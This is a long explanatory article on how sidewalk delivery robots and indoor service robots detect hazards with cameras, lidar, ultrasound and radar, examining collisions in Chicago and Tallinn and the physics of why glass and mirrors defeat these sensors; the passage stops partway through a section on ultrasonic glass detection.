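# How reliably delivery and service robots detect hazards with cameras and lidar

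## How does a delivery or service robot detect a hazard?

A delivery robot is a small electric vehicle that carries meals, groceries or parcels over short distances with nobody on board. Many drive on sidewalks. Service robots work indoors, where they move shelves and pallets through warehouses, scrub floors in shops, bring towels to hotel rooms and carry medicines through hospitals. Both kinds share space with people who are mostly busy with something else, so they need to detect hazards. A hazard is anything the robot could harm or that could harm the robot, such as a person, an obstacle, a drop in the ground or moving traffic.

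### The machines

Starship, an early entrant, says its six-wheeled robots have covered more than 6 million miles in 20 countries. Serve Robotics, which began inside the courier firm Postmates, had over 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025. Dot, from the delivery platform DoorDash, is larger and uses roads and bike lanes as well as sidewalks. According to DoorDash's *Meet Dot*, it travels at cycling speed on the road and walking speed on the sidewalk. Fortune (2025) reported a top speed of 20 mph and a weight of 350 pounds.

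Research robots are often far lighter. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025) fitted a model-car chassis with sensors and sent it on 101 trips around the campus of KTH, a university in Stockholm. They steered it by hand for safety and capped its speed to match a delivery robot's.

The table lists the published figures. Starship's figures come from a specification sheet reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of robot navigation. Dot's height and sensor count come from The Robot Report.

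| Robot | Top speed | Weight | Height | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 6 km/h | 35 kg | 57 cm | 12 cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, time-of-flight cameras |
| Serve, third generation | 18 km/h | – | – | cameras, lidar, ultrasonic sensors |
| Dot | 32 km/h | 159 kg | 137 cm | 8 outside cameras, 4 radars, 3 lidars |
| KTH research robot | 5.8 km/h | 6.5 kg | 68 cm | stereo camera, lidar |

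Indoor robots mostly move at walking pace or slower. Serve also owns Moxi, a hospital robot that carries medicines and lab samples along corridors, rides elevators and passes through secured doors using a badge reader. Warehouse vehicles usually travel at 1 to 2 metres per second, but a loaded one can weigh a tonne. Many have a safety-rated laser scanner at shin height that stops the vehicle when anything enters a set zone around it.

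Camera height matters for detection nearly as much as speed. A camera 50 cm above the pavement views a spot on the ground 5 m ahead at a downward angle of less than 6 degrees. At 1.5 m, roughly where a car might carry its camera, the angle is about 17 degrees. A hole or a downward step therefore takes up very little of a low camera's picture, and one pedestrian close in front can block the view of everything behind.

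### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction. It is the robot's best sensor for recognising signs, traffic lights and a person's posture, but a single image does not record distance. A 90 cm child 3 m away and a 1.8 m adult 6 m away have the same height in pixels. The pedestrian detector in *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot–Pedestrians Interactions* (Tushe and Farooq, 2025) uses one camera, so it needed an additional neural network to estimate depth from shading, perspective and overlap. This network ranks parts of the scene as nearer or farther but does not give distances in metres.

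A stereo camera recovers metres by geometry. Two lenses a fixed distance apart (the baseline) photograph the same scene, and software looks for the same point in both pictures. The nearer the point, the more it shifts from one picture to the other:

distance = focal length in pixels × baseline ÷ shift in pixels.

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a post 3 m away shifts by 28 pixels between the two images, and a post 12 m away shifts by only 7. If the software misjudges the shift by one pixel, the distance estimate is off by about 11 cm at 3 m and by up to 2 m at 12 m. The software also needs visible detail to match the images, and a blank white wall has none and a dark street very little.

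An active depth camera supplies its own light, normally infrared. Some models project a pattern of dots and calculate distance from how far the dots shift. Time-of-flight cameras, which Starship uses, measure how long the light takes to return to each pixel. Both types work in the dark and on blank walls, but their range is usually a few metres, and direct sunlight contains enough infrared to overwhelm the signal.

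Lidar does the timing with a laser. The sensor fires a pulse, registers the reflection and computes

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300 million metres per second. If the reflection of a lidar pulse arrives 40 nanoseconds after the sensor sends the pulse, the light has travelled 12 m there and back, so the object is 6 m away. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, many thousands of times a second, to produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud.

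Lidar works without daylight and measures the position of a surface to within centimetres, but it gives little information about what the surface belongs to. It also relies on light returning to the sensor, and clear glass lets most of the pulse through, a mirror deflects it, and black cloth absorbs much of it. Raindrops produce reflections of their own. Beams half a degree apart are 9 cm apart at a distance of 10 m, so lidar can miss a horizontal cable that hangs between them. A scanner that sweeps only one horizontal plane at shin height will detect the legs of a table but miss the tabletop.

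Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air, so the echo from an object 1 metre away returns in about 6 milliseconds. The pulse spreads out in a cone, so the sensor gives only a rough direction. Ultrasonic sensors can detect glass, which reflects sound well, but thick clothing can absorb the pulse. Radar uses radio waves to measure both distance and closing speed, and it works through fog and rain. However, it produces blurred outlines, and people reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do.

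Finally, the bumper is a strip with a switch or pressure sensor behind it that registers contact. It gives no advance warning, so it protects a person only if the robot can stop within the few centimetres that the strip compresses. It also cannot detect a drop, such as the top of a staircase.

Cost largely determines which of these sensors a robot carries. Starship's Kristjan Korjus told a London conference in 2018 that its robots cost $5,500 and that the company wanted to reach $2,250. At that price, he said, "every sensor is quite crappy" (MIT Technology Review, *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers*, 2018). Tushe and Farooq defend using a single camera because stereo cameras and lidar need computing power and electricity that a light robot can hardly spare. Serve, by contrast, expects sensor prices to fall, considers it too early to economise on them, and tries to save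 on labour instead. According to The Robot Report, DoorDash started with three high-resolution lidars and plans to replace them with cheaper automotive ones. Serve's fleet of 2,000 robots with lidar is reasonable evidence against the claim that lidar cannot scale, although the company is still losing money.

### One obstacle, from raw data to brake

Suppose someone has left a wheeled garbage bin across the sidewalk, and a robot 8 m away is approaching it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot would reach the bin in five seconds. In that time, a camera running at ten frames per second would take fifty pictures of the bin, and the robot would also collect a stream of lidar or depth readings.

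The pictures go to an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise certain categories. Tong and colleagues used versions of YOLO, a family of detectors that locate and classify objects in one pass over the image, as did Tushe and Farooq. For each object, the detector outputs a rectangle, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Serve says its models identify things including sidewalk surfaces, intersections, doorways, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles.

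A rectangle around a pedestrian gives their position in the picture but not on the street, so the software on the KTH robot combined each rectangle with the stereo camera's depth map to place the person in three dimensions. A separate network divided the picture into regions, and the software transferred the sidewalk region to the point cloud to identify which points belonged to the sidewalk and how wide the free path was.

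An object detector may not draw a rectangle around a fallen bin, perhaps because its training pictures contained no bins, or none lying on their side. The bin can still appear in the obstacle map, which is commonly a grid of small cells covering the ground around the robot. Software takes the points from the lidar or depth camera, sets aside those at ground level, and marks the cells containing the remaining points as occupied. The robot treats a metre-high cluster of points as an obstacle whether it comes from a bin, a sofa or a person in costume. If no points come back where pavement should be, the software can also mark a possible drop.

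A robot with a map built from lidar points can avoid an object that its software has not recognized. This is useful because sidewalks contain more kinds of object than any training set, and a trick that fools image recognition does not change the map. But the map does not show whether a shape is a child about to run, and a surface that returns no points leaves its part of the map empty. Image recognition can fill these gaps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026), the extra computing power of Serve's newest robots lets them identify bus shelters and particular kinds of vegetation. A robot that recognizes a shelter by its frame and roof could treat the glass between the posts as solid even when the lidar detects nothing there. A robot with one camera and no distance sensor has no independent map of this kind to use when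 recognition fails.

Meanwhile the software estimates the robot's own position, a task known as localization. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres between tall buildings, more than the width of most sidewalks, so many robots also match their lidar points or camera images to a stored map. In Vision Systems Design's *Mobile Robots Use Machine Vision to Deliver Food*, the lidar maker Ouster describes a sidewalk robot that uses one sensor both to fix its position and to build a live 3D map of its surroundings. An error in the position estimate can lead to a wrong path even when the stored map is correct. If the map contains a wall and the estimate is half a metre off, the robot may steer for a gap that is really half a metre to one side.

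The planner then chooses a path and a speed. Starship says its robot slows down for an object beside it and stops for one in front. For moving objects, the software must also predict where they will be, and Serve uses learned models for that. Serve has also replaced hand-written navigation rules with a learned model that uses lidar and camera data. It claims a third fewer human interventions and over 50% more speed in crowded places, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama, *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*. Neither figure measures detection, and interventions can fall because the robot copes better or because it hesitates less.

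If the bin still blocks the way, the robot brakes. Serve's robots have an automatic emergency brake that overrides a remote supervisor's command, and a mechanical brake that engages when power or computing fails. The emergency brake relies on the sensors. The mechanical brake does not help when the sensors miss a hazard, because power and computing are still working.

The last link in detection is the remote operator, a person who watches or steers the robot from a distance. Starship says a remote assistant monitors its robots constantly. At Serve, one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once because the robots can drive for periods without anyone watching their movement, which the industry calls Level 4 autonomy. Serve's robots request help when they are stuck, for example when stopped in front of the bin, but if a robot has not detected the bin, nothing triggers a request and the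 robot will reach it before anyone looks at the screen.

### Misses, false alarms and other errors

A robot can miss a real hazard or raise a false alarm, which means detecting a hazard that is not there. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Tushe and Farooq discarded detections with a confidence below 0.6, which removed many false alarms from shadows and cluttered backgrounds but would also remove a real pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.55.

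Published scores often describe only one side of this trade-off. Tushe and Farooq report a precision above 0.85 on MOT17, a collection of street videos. This means that more than 85% of their detections were real people, but it does not give the share of people detected. Their tracking accuracy is more informative because it also counts misses. It starts at 1 and subtracts all misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups, divided by the total number of times a person appears in a frame. Their scores were between 0.34 and 0.47. Even at 0.47, the errors equal 53% of appearances. With precision above 0.85, false alarms can account for at most 18 percentage points, so misses and identity mix-ups must account for at least 35. Many people in such videos are distant or half hidden, though, and none were about to be hit by a robot.

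On a sidewalk, the encounter matters more than the individual frame. An encounter is one approach to one hazard, from when the robot could first see it until the robot passes it, stops or makes contact. A robot can miss a bin in ten scattered frames out of fifty and still stop in time. But the usual causes of misses, such as a dark coat at night or a pane of glass, persist from frame to frame. One cause can therefore make the robot miss a hazard throughout an encounter, whereas fifty misses in a row would practically never occur if each frame failed independently one time in five.

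Robustness is how well detection works in conditions that differ from those in which the developers trained and tested the system. The difference may be accidental, as with rain, darkness or glass, or deliberate, as with adversarial patches and spoofing. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make an image-recognition model err. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal, such as a well-timed laser pulse, that the sensor registers as real. The distinction affects how to interpret test results. Ten thousand uneventful deliveries are evidence about how a robot handles ordinary weather and streets, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle an attacker searching for a pattern that causes an error.

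A robot can also hit a hazard that it has detected. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) reports trials in which TerraSentia, a small wheeled robot, had to avoid a staircase. A deliberately simple planner steered toward the furthest passable point in view. In every recorded failure of the wheeled robot, the map had marked the hazard zone correctly but the planner cut through it on the way to a distant goal, so a better camera would not have helped. Supervisors can also send a robot toward a collision by mistake, which is part of the reason Serve's robots have an emergency brake.

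Bystanders can seldom tell whether a robot's error came from perception, planning or remote control. In March 2026, a Serve robot and one from its competitor Coco broke the glass of two Chicago bus shelters. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* noted that neither company explained the cause.

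## What do the recorded collisions show?

Serve and Coco did not initially explain why their robots broke the two Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, but both had offered explanations by early May. Starship also offered an explanation after one of its robots collided with a bus in Tallinn that October. These are the most detailed public explanations of why sidewalk robots hit things, and all come from the operators, who hold the sensor logs.

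### Two bus shelters in Chicago

On Sunday, March 22, a Serve robot drove into the side of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighborhood. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security footage from a nearby construction company that shows the robot rolling straight into a glass panel, which shatters over it. A second video shows the robot edging away as shards fall from its lid. The crash injured nobody.

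Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, later explained what had gone wrong in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article republished by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The robots use three internal sensors and several cameras. Kashani calls this the Swiss cheese approach because every layer has holes, but the next layer normally covers them. He said that all three sensors failed at once at the shelter, and that the robot's video showed the glass was difficult to see.

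On this account, perception failed, so the planner had no obstacle to steer around and the emergency brake had nothing to react to. "Failed" could mean that the sensors broke, or that they worked normally but registered nothing from a clear pane. The second is much more likely, because three breakdowns at the same moment would be very unlikely. *Incident 1567* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also describes sensors that did not detect the wall.

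Kashani did not name the three sensors in that article. Serve's robots carry ultrasonic sensors, and glass reflects sound well. If one of the three was ultrasonic, something else must explain why it missed the glass, such as the panel's angle or an echo that returned too late for the robot to stop. If none of them was, the robot hit the glass despite carrying a sensor suited to detecting it.

Published accounts disagree about when the crash happened. GRASP Lab's article says it was about 4 p.m. and cloudy, while the head of the construction company told The Spokesman-Review that it happened in the morning. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, was willing to bet that changing light and reflections played a part, but said it was hard to know. He said dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in winter, and a rainstorm can wash it clear again. Without an agreed time, people outside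 the robot company can do little to test whether the light contributed.

The Coco robot hit a glass shelter near North Avenue and Larrabee Street at about 8:30 a.m. on March 24. Coco's robots have all-round cameras and laser sensors, and remote operators help to steer them. Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations and safety, blamed "a combination of environmental conditions and operator judgment" and said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". He said dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and an operator had decided to go through the shelter to get around one of its posts.

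A sensor that is working properly but does not register a pane of glass in front of it has still missed a hazard. Coco's crash therefore combined a missed hazard with a poor decision by the operator. The robot would not have met the glass if the operator had kept to the open sidewalk, and the software could have overridden the operator and stopped the robot if the sensors had detected the glass. Hansen's account does not make clear whether the operator overlooked the pane or knew about it and misjudged the gap. An operator who relies on the robot's cameras is a weak check on them, because poor light that degrades their images also limits what the operator can see.

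After the collisions, Serve updated its software so that its robots slow down around bus shelters, and according to the AI Incident Database it also updated its perception software and hardware. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training. Coco's rule is firmer because it removes the judgement about visibility that went wrong. Slowing down gives Serve's sensors more time and softens any impact, but a robot that cannot detect a glass pane at any distance will still hit it.

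Both measures also depend on a person or system identifying the shelter, whether from a map or from its posts and roof. They would not prevent collisions with a glass door or a shop window. Serve's changes to perception might prevent them, but the database entry does not describe those changes.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday, October 26, 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in central Tallinn, and a city bus hit it. The Starship robot was working for the delivery platform Bolt. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, published the next day by the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News, gives the bus company's account. The company, Tallinn Transport, said the robot had entered on red, which the driver and other road users confirmed. The driver braked sharply, and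 standing passengers fell.

Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes footage of the collision from two cameras on the bus. The outside camera shows the robot crossing in front of the bus without stopping, and then the bus pushing it along the road. The cabin camera shows passengers losing their balance and some coming out of their seats. The braking caused the injuries, so the robot's low weight and speed did not protect the passengers.

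TLT reported that up to nine people were injured. MixNews' *Робот уехал, пассажиры пострадали* (2026) calls this a preliminary estimate of eight or nine people and notes that the ERR report gave neither the exact number nor the severity of the injuries. ERR News' later article *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* suggests that most were minor. The driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, and nobody did, so he and the control centre agreed that the bus should continue its route. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health.

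Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, attributed the crossing to a misread traffic signal. It was dark, an illuminated advertisement stood behind the lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Aaviksoo added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, which sounds like a broken part. Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin* describes, in Spanish, a fault in the robot's sensitivity to light, which could equally mean a camera or software that performs poorly around bright lamps at night. The Spanish version fits better with the rest of his explanation and with his statement to ERR News that the improvements would be mainly in software.

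The misread signal explains why the robot set off, but not why it drove in front of a bus. Under Estonian rules, a delivery robot must make sure that a crossing is safe and give way, so a green light would not have been enough to justify crossing. Aaviksoo said the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching it. Either the bus was too far away to detect, something hid it, or the robot's sensors detected it and the software misjudged the bus's path.

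A robot crossing 7 m of road at 6 km/h, the top speed listed for Starship's machines, takes about 4.2 seconds. In that time, a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 47 m. To cross safely without relying on the signal, the robot would have to detect the bus from at least that far away, in the dark, with a camera about as high as a car's bumper. If it cannot, it depends on the traffic light, and misreading the light once is enough to put it in front of a bus. The press accounts do not give the time at which the sensors first registered the bus, so it is unclear whether Starship also has a problem with detecting vehicles.

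Starship and TLT also disagree about what happened next. TLT board member Andrei Novikov said that the robot "fled, if you can put it that way". Aaviksoo replied that the robot had contacted Starship's support team, which moved it off the road, and had then waited at the curb for about ten minutes. The staff saw no police or ambulance, and the bus had driven on. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the robot could have waited ten minutes and still left before the police came. The support team knew about the collision but could not see the people who had fallen inside the bus, which shows a limit of remote supervision.

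In the same interview, Aaviksoo said that Starship does not watch its robots constantly because it has several thousand of them, and doing so would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. This contradicts the company's description of a remote assistant who monitors them at all times. Staff take over when a robot connects to them for safety reasons or after an incident. Neither a misread red light nor an undetected obstacle triggers such a connection.

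Starship told the German news agency dpa that its robots had crossed this junction more than 4,000 times and that such incidents were rare, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). That total presumably includes crossings in daylight and crossings where the robot arrived on green, which don't test the fault Starship describes. Judging how often the fault occurs would require knowing how many times a robot arrived after dark with the advertisement lit and the signal red, which could be a small fraction of 4,000.

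Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. The latest report listed there dates from November 8, and the entry links no document from a regulator or a court, so what is known about the cause still comes from the company's preliminary explanation. A police investigation is open, and an insurer may also have to decide whether the robot caused the accident. In Estonia, injured passengers can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of fault, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the robot's owner if the robot was the cause.

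An earlier collision in Tallinn happened in daylight, at 1:44 p.m. on April 22, 2020, when a delivery robot drove into the right wheel of a bus that was turning a corner in the Mustamäe district. The driver told Rus.Postimees (*Невозможное возможно?*) that the robot had been waiting on the sidewalk and set off when a third of the bus was already around the corner. The driver also said that a representative of the robot's owner at first insisted this could not happen, but accepted it after watching the recording. Both vehicles were scratched. The article gives no technical cause, so the robot may have failed to detect the side of the bus, or may have detected it but predicted its path wrongly.

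### Injury claims and other collisions

A Serve robot and a Waymo robotaxi collided in West Hollywood on December 27, 2024. According to the summary in *Serve Robotics*, the AI Incident Database's page on the company's incidents, the collision reportedly happened at low speed after the robot moved into a turning lane as the robotaxi approached. The summary does not record whether either vehicle had detected the other, or whether software or a supervisor had chosen the robot's path.

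A 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its sidewalk robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). No court finding supports her claim so far. If her account is accurate, a failure to recognise a person on the ground would not explain this well, because the robot's obstacle map should still mark the space she occupies. Repeated contact would suggest a blind area close to the robot, or a planner that kept retrying a blocked path. The robot's log could show which of these occurred, or that events differed from her account.

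A man in New Jersey says a robot struck him while he was riding a bicycle. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company for Repeatedly Striking and Injuring* (Cortright, 2026) reported in July that he planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. This too is an allegation, with even less supporting detail.

A 2025 video from Los Angeles shows a Serve robot and a man on a mobility scooter colliding on a sidewalk. Such footage cannot show what the robot had detected. A robot that stops or turns in front of a scooter may have detected it but stopped or turned at the wrong time.

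People can also trip over robots that have detected them. A 33-year-old Chicago man said that he fell over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus in the autumn of 2025, and that he needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve's representative said that he "simply walked away" without visible marks, although the company later processed a claim on his behalf.

### Common features and missing cases

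The companies partly blamed poor visibility for the collisions in West Town, at the Coco shelter and in Tallinn. Serve said only that the glass was difficult to see, while Coco and Starship blamed the light. These explanations are plausible, but they are also convenient for the companies. Clouds, clean glass and lit advertisements are common on city streets, so a robot that works there has to cope with them. An operator may be right that such collisions are rare, but they can still result from a permanent weakness in the robot.

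The companies' first fixes were also local. Serve slowed its robots near shelters, Coco banned its operators from driving through them, and Starship avoided one junction. These precautions are sensible and a company can take them within days, but they do not show that the robots have become better at detecting glass in general or at reading signals at night. Even if no more crashes happened at the same spots, that would not show it either.

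These cases are not a representative sample. Videos of shattering glass attract attention, and both Chicago crashes went viral. A robot that brushes against a pensioner's shopping bag or stops just short of a child will seldom be reported in a newspaper. Official records do not supply the missing cases. Maria Pashkevich of Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that its accident system contained no delivery-robot accidents with human casualties, but that some incidents may never have been reported to the police. Chicago added a category for complaints about the robots to its city hotline only in December 2025, more than a year after the robots first appeared there.

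Incident registers have the same bias because they draw on press reports. The AI Incident Database created its entry for the Serve crash on July 4, more than three months after the event, and based it on a single news article. Its list for Serve omits the collision with the mobility scooter. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* is an even weaker source, with a summary labeled "AI generated". It attributes the crashes to navigation system failures, although Coco partly blamed an operator's decision, and it mentions a similar crash in Valence without details.

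Repetition can also make an uncertain figure look firm. The bus company TLT gave a preliminary estimate of "up to nine" injured in Tallinn, which became nine in El Cronista and "at least nine" in Wilkins. The number appears in reports in five languages, but they all rely on that one estimate.

Lawsuits are selective in a different way, because they require an injured person who can identify the operator and is willing to go to court. The complaint gives only that person's version. Companies can settle smaller claims before they reach court, as Serve apparently did with the man who tripped. Court cases therefore tend to involve serious injuries and disputed facts, and they provide little information about broken property or harmless contact.

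The recorded collisions show that commercial robots miss glass and misread signals on ordinary streets, with consequences for people nearby. They cannot show how often this happens, because the press does not report successful detections or most failures that cause no damage. If a robot fails to detect a pane of glass but happens to pass beside it, the failure appears only in the company's logs, if at all.

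## Why do robots drive into glass?

Serve and Coco both described the Chicago shelter glass as hard to detect. A clean pane lets most light through and reflects the rest in a single direction, usually away from the lidar or depth camera.

### Where the laser light goes

Light slows down when it passes from air into glass, and some of it reflects at the boundary. The refractive index n expresses how much a material slows light. It is 1 for air and about 1.5 for ordinary glass. For a beam that strikes the surface at right angles,

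reflected share = ((n of glass − n of air) ÷ (n of glass + n of air))² = (0.5 ÷ 2.5)² = 0.04.

Each surface therefore reflects 4% of the light. A pane has a front and a back, so it reflects about 8% in total and lets about 92% through.

Glass is smooth and reflects light like a mirror, so most lidar beams that hit it bounce away from the sensor. The 8% of the light that glass reflects would be more than enough to detect if it came back. A painted wall returns far less than that to the sensor's small lens, but its rough surface scatters light in all directions, so a little reaches the sensor from almost any angle. If a lidar is 1 m from a shop window, a beam that meets the glass at right angles comes straight back, but a beam 10 degrees away from that one returns 35 cm to the side of the sensor. If the lens is a few centimetres wide, only beams within about a degree of the perpendicular produce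 a direct return.

The other beams mostly pass through the window, hit whatever is behind it and return through the pane. After two passes they still have about 85% of the brightness they would have had without the glass, so the lidar measures the back wall of the shop correctly. The mapping software then marks the wall as occupied and usually marks every cell between the sensor and the wall as free, because the beam seems to have crossed them without hitting anything. One of those cells contains the window, so the robot's map shows a clear path through the glass.

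Glass reflects more light at shallow angles. The first surface reflects about 39% of a beam that arrives 80 degrees from the perpendicular. A robot driving alongside a glass façade can therefore pick up strong reflections of the street while receiving almost nothing from the façade itself.

When a lidar pulse hits glass, it can return from the pane, from an object behind it, or from an object on the robot's side that the beam reaches by reflection (Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024, *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization*). One pulse can produce all three returns, but many lidars keep only two, such as the strongest and the last. In an example from *Mapping with Reflection* (Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger, 2019), the reflected object gives the strongest return and the object behind the glass gives the last. The pane's return arrives first but is weaker,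 so the lidar discards it and the navigation software never receives it.

For *3DRef*, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024) carried three lidars through indoor spaces and labelled every point. In one sequence, from an office floor with floor-to-ceiling windows and glass railings, 2.2% of an Ouster lidar's points were on glass, 3.6% were on objects behind glass and 1.7% were reflections. For a Livox lidar, the shares were 5.3%, 19.3% and 14.3%. For every point on glass, the Ouster recorded more than two points that were behind it or were reflections, and the Livox recorded more than six. The researchers chose these places for their reflective surfaces, so the shares will be lower in most buildings, but the difference between the two sensors still matters when choosing a lidar.

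### Mirrors and phantom space

A lidar calculates distance as if its light travelled straight out and back, but a mirror redirects nearly all the light that hits it. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) points out that the distance formula holds only for light that has scattered once. Suppose a mirror hangs 2 m in front of a robot, and a beam bounces off it and reaches a wall 3 m from the mirror. The light has travelled 5 m each way, so the lidar places a wall 5 m straight ahead, which is 3 m behind the mirror. The map then contains an open space that does not exist, and the planner may send the robot into it.

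Reflections can also block a robot that has room to move. A reflection in a glass partition appears in the map as a wall in the room beyond. If the robot later enters that room through the door, its map shows a wall across open floor. Zhao and Schwertfeger describe robots that avoid such phantom walls and fail to plan a route. Reflections can also upset localization, since the robot may try to match phantom points to its stored map. In one map that Li and colleagues built from 187 scans near windows and mirrors, 11% of the points (696,138 of 6,335,959) were reflections. Ordinary glass and mirrors can cause these errors, but someone could also place a mirror on purpose to produce them.

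### Why cameras see the background, and why dirt helps

A camera pointed at a window receives about 92% of the light from the scene behind the glass and about 8% of the light from the scene in front of the glass. The reflection looks as bright as the background when the scene in front is about 12 times brighter. That happens when a sunlit street faces a dim shop, and the window then looks like a mirror. Under an overcast sky, a bus shelter has similar light on both sides, so its panes show mostly the background.

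Stereo cameras also have difficulty with glass. The pane has no texture of its own, so the software matches details of the background or the reflection and calculates the distance to those.

Neural networks can learn to outline glass from indirect evidence such as frames, handles and faint reflections, but they depend heavily on their training pictures. Zhao and Schwertfeger tested a network called EBLNet, dividing the area where the predicted and true glass regions overlap by the total area the two cover. EBLNet scored 88.7% on the glass dataset it came from but 60.5% on their new indoor pictures. A second network, GlassSemNet, fell from 90.8% to 53.7%. Retraining EBLNet on the new dataset raised its score to 86.7%, but that dataset covers only three indoor settings, so the improvement may not carry over to other buildings. Delivery robots regularly encounter unfamiliar buildings, so the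 lower scores are more relevant to them.

Dirt makes glass easier to detect because dust grains scatter light in all directions, as a painted wall does. The lidar gets a return from the pane at many angles, and the camera has specks to focus on and match. This explains Vijay Kumar's remark about winter grime on shelter panes. *TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) reports that settled dust made one pane in its tests show up as an ordinary obstacle without special processing.

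### Two ways to get glass wrong

A robot that treated every gap between two posts as glass would avoid every pane, but it could never use an open door. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides space into cubes called voxels and requires the map to mark every voxel that contains glass as occupied and every voxel that contains no surface as free. Breaking the first requirement is a miss, and breaking the second is a false alarm, which the paper calls spill because the imaginary glass spills into space the robot could use.

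To satisfy either rule, the software must both recognise that a picture contains glass and put the pane in the right place. If it detects a pane 4 m long and places one end correctly but draws the pane 10 degrees off, the other end will be 69 cm out of place. The robot's map can then show part of a sidewalk as blocked and the true position of the glass as open.

False detections are also easier to notice than missed panes. A robot that stops for glass that isn't there delays a delivery, and an operator soon notices. A missed pane causes no trouble until a robot drives into it. A developer who tunes a system to reduce the number of stuck robots may therefore increase the number of missed panes without knowing it.

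### Using the one beam that comes back

The TOPGN method detects glass by the strong return from the beam that meets it at right angles. If the pane is vertical, that beam is horizontal and hits the glass at the lidar's height, so the pane appears as a bright spot at that height, with little above or below it. A person or a brick wall, by contrast, is bright at several heights.

To detect glass, Weerakoon and colleagues mounted a lidar about half a metre above the floor on a small research robot. Their software sorts the returns into three height layers, the middle one extending 20 cm above and below the sensor. For each layer, it adds up the intensity of the returns in each 5 cm square of the floor plan. Where a patch of squares is bright in the middle layer and dim in the other two, the software draws a short line at right angles to the beam, extends it by the robot's radius on both sides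 and treats everything beyond it as blocked. The line moves as the robot moves. The method needs no earlier map and runs about 46 times a second on a laptop processor.

TOPGN was tested in five settings with ten runs each, including a doorway with one glass door open and one closed, an outdoor area in low light, and a laboratory with mirrors and sheets of clear plastic. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or freezing. The robot succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with TOPGN, but in only 2 when the same planner used an ordinary flat laser scan. With TransLab, a camera-based network, it succeeded in 10. Many of the TransLab failures happened because the network mistook free space for glass, which made the robot freeze.

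This is strong evidence that intensity helps, since the planner stayed the same and only the detection changed. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because TOPGN's perfect scores in two settings came from only ten runs each, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

Weerakoon and colleagues also list cases in which the method fails:

- **Sharp inward corners and thin edges.** An open glass door beside a curved glass wall misled the software, and a pane seen edge-on may return too few points.
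- **Tilted glass.** The bright spot moves out of the middle layer. By simple geometry, a tilt of about 6 degrees is enough at a distance of 2 m.
- **Close range.** A lidar can miss obstacles nearer than about 1.5 m.
- **Narrow passages.** The extended line can cover the opening, so the robot freezes, and errors in the robot's estimated position make this worse.
- **Unsuitable sensors.** The method needs a 3D lidar with enough vertical detail, mounted high enough for a layer below it.

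The last condition excludes the flat scanners common on indoor vehicles. The researchers also give a proof that a path crossing none of the lines avoids all the glass nearby at that instant. The proof assumes that the panes are smooth and unobstructed, and that the nearest point of each one produces a detectable bright spot. Most of the listed failures occur when one of those assumptions is false.

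### Adding sound

Ultrasound offers separate evidence of glass because sound does not go through it, as Malakhi Hopkins explains in the article republished by GRASP Lab. In *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025) combined a time-of-flight camera with one ultrasonic sensor on a 280 g drone. Their work is relevant to cheap ground robots, which, like a drone this light, have little power to spare.

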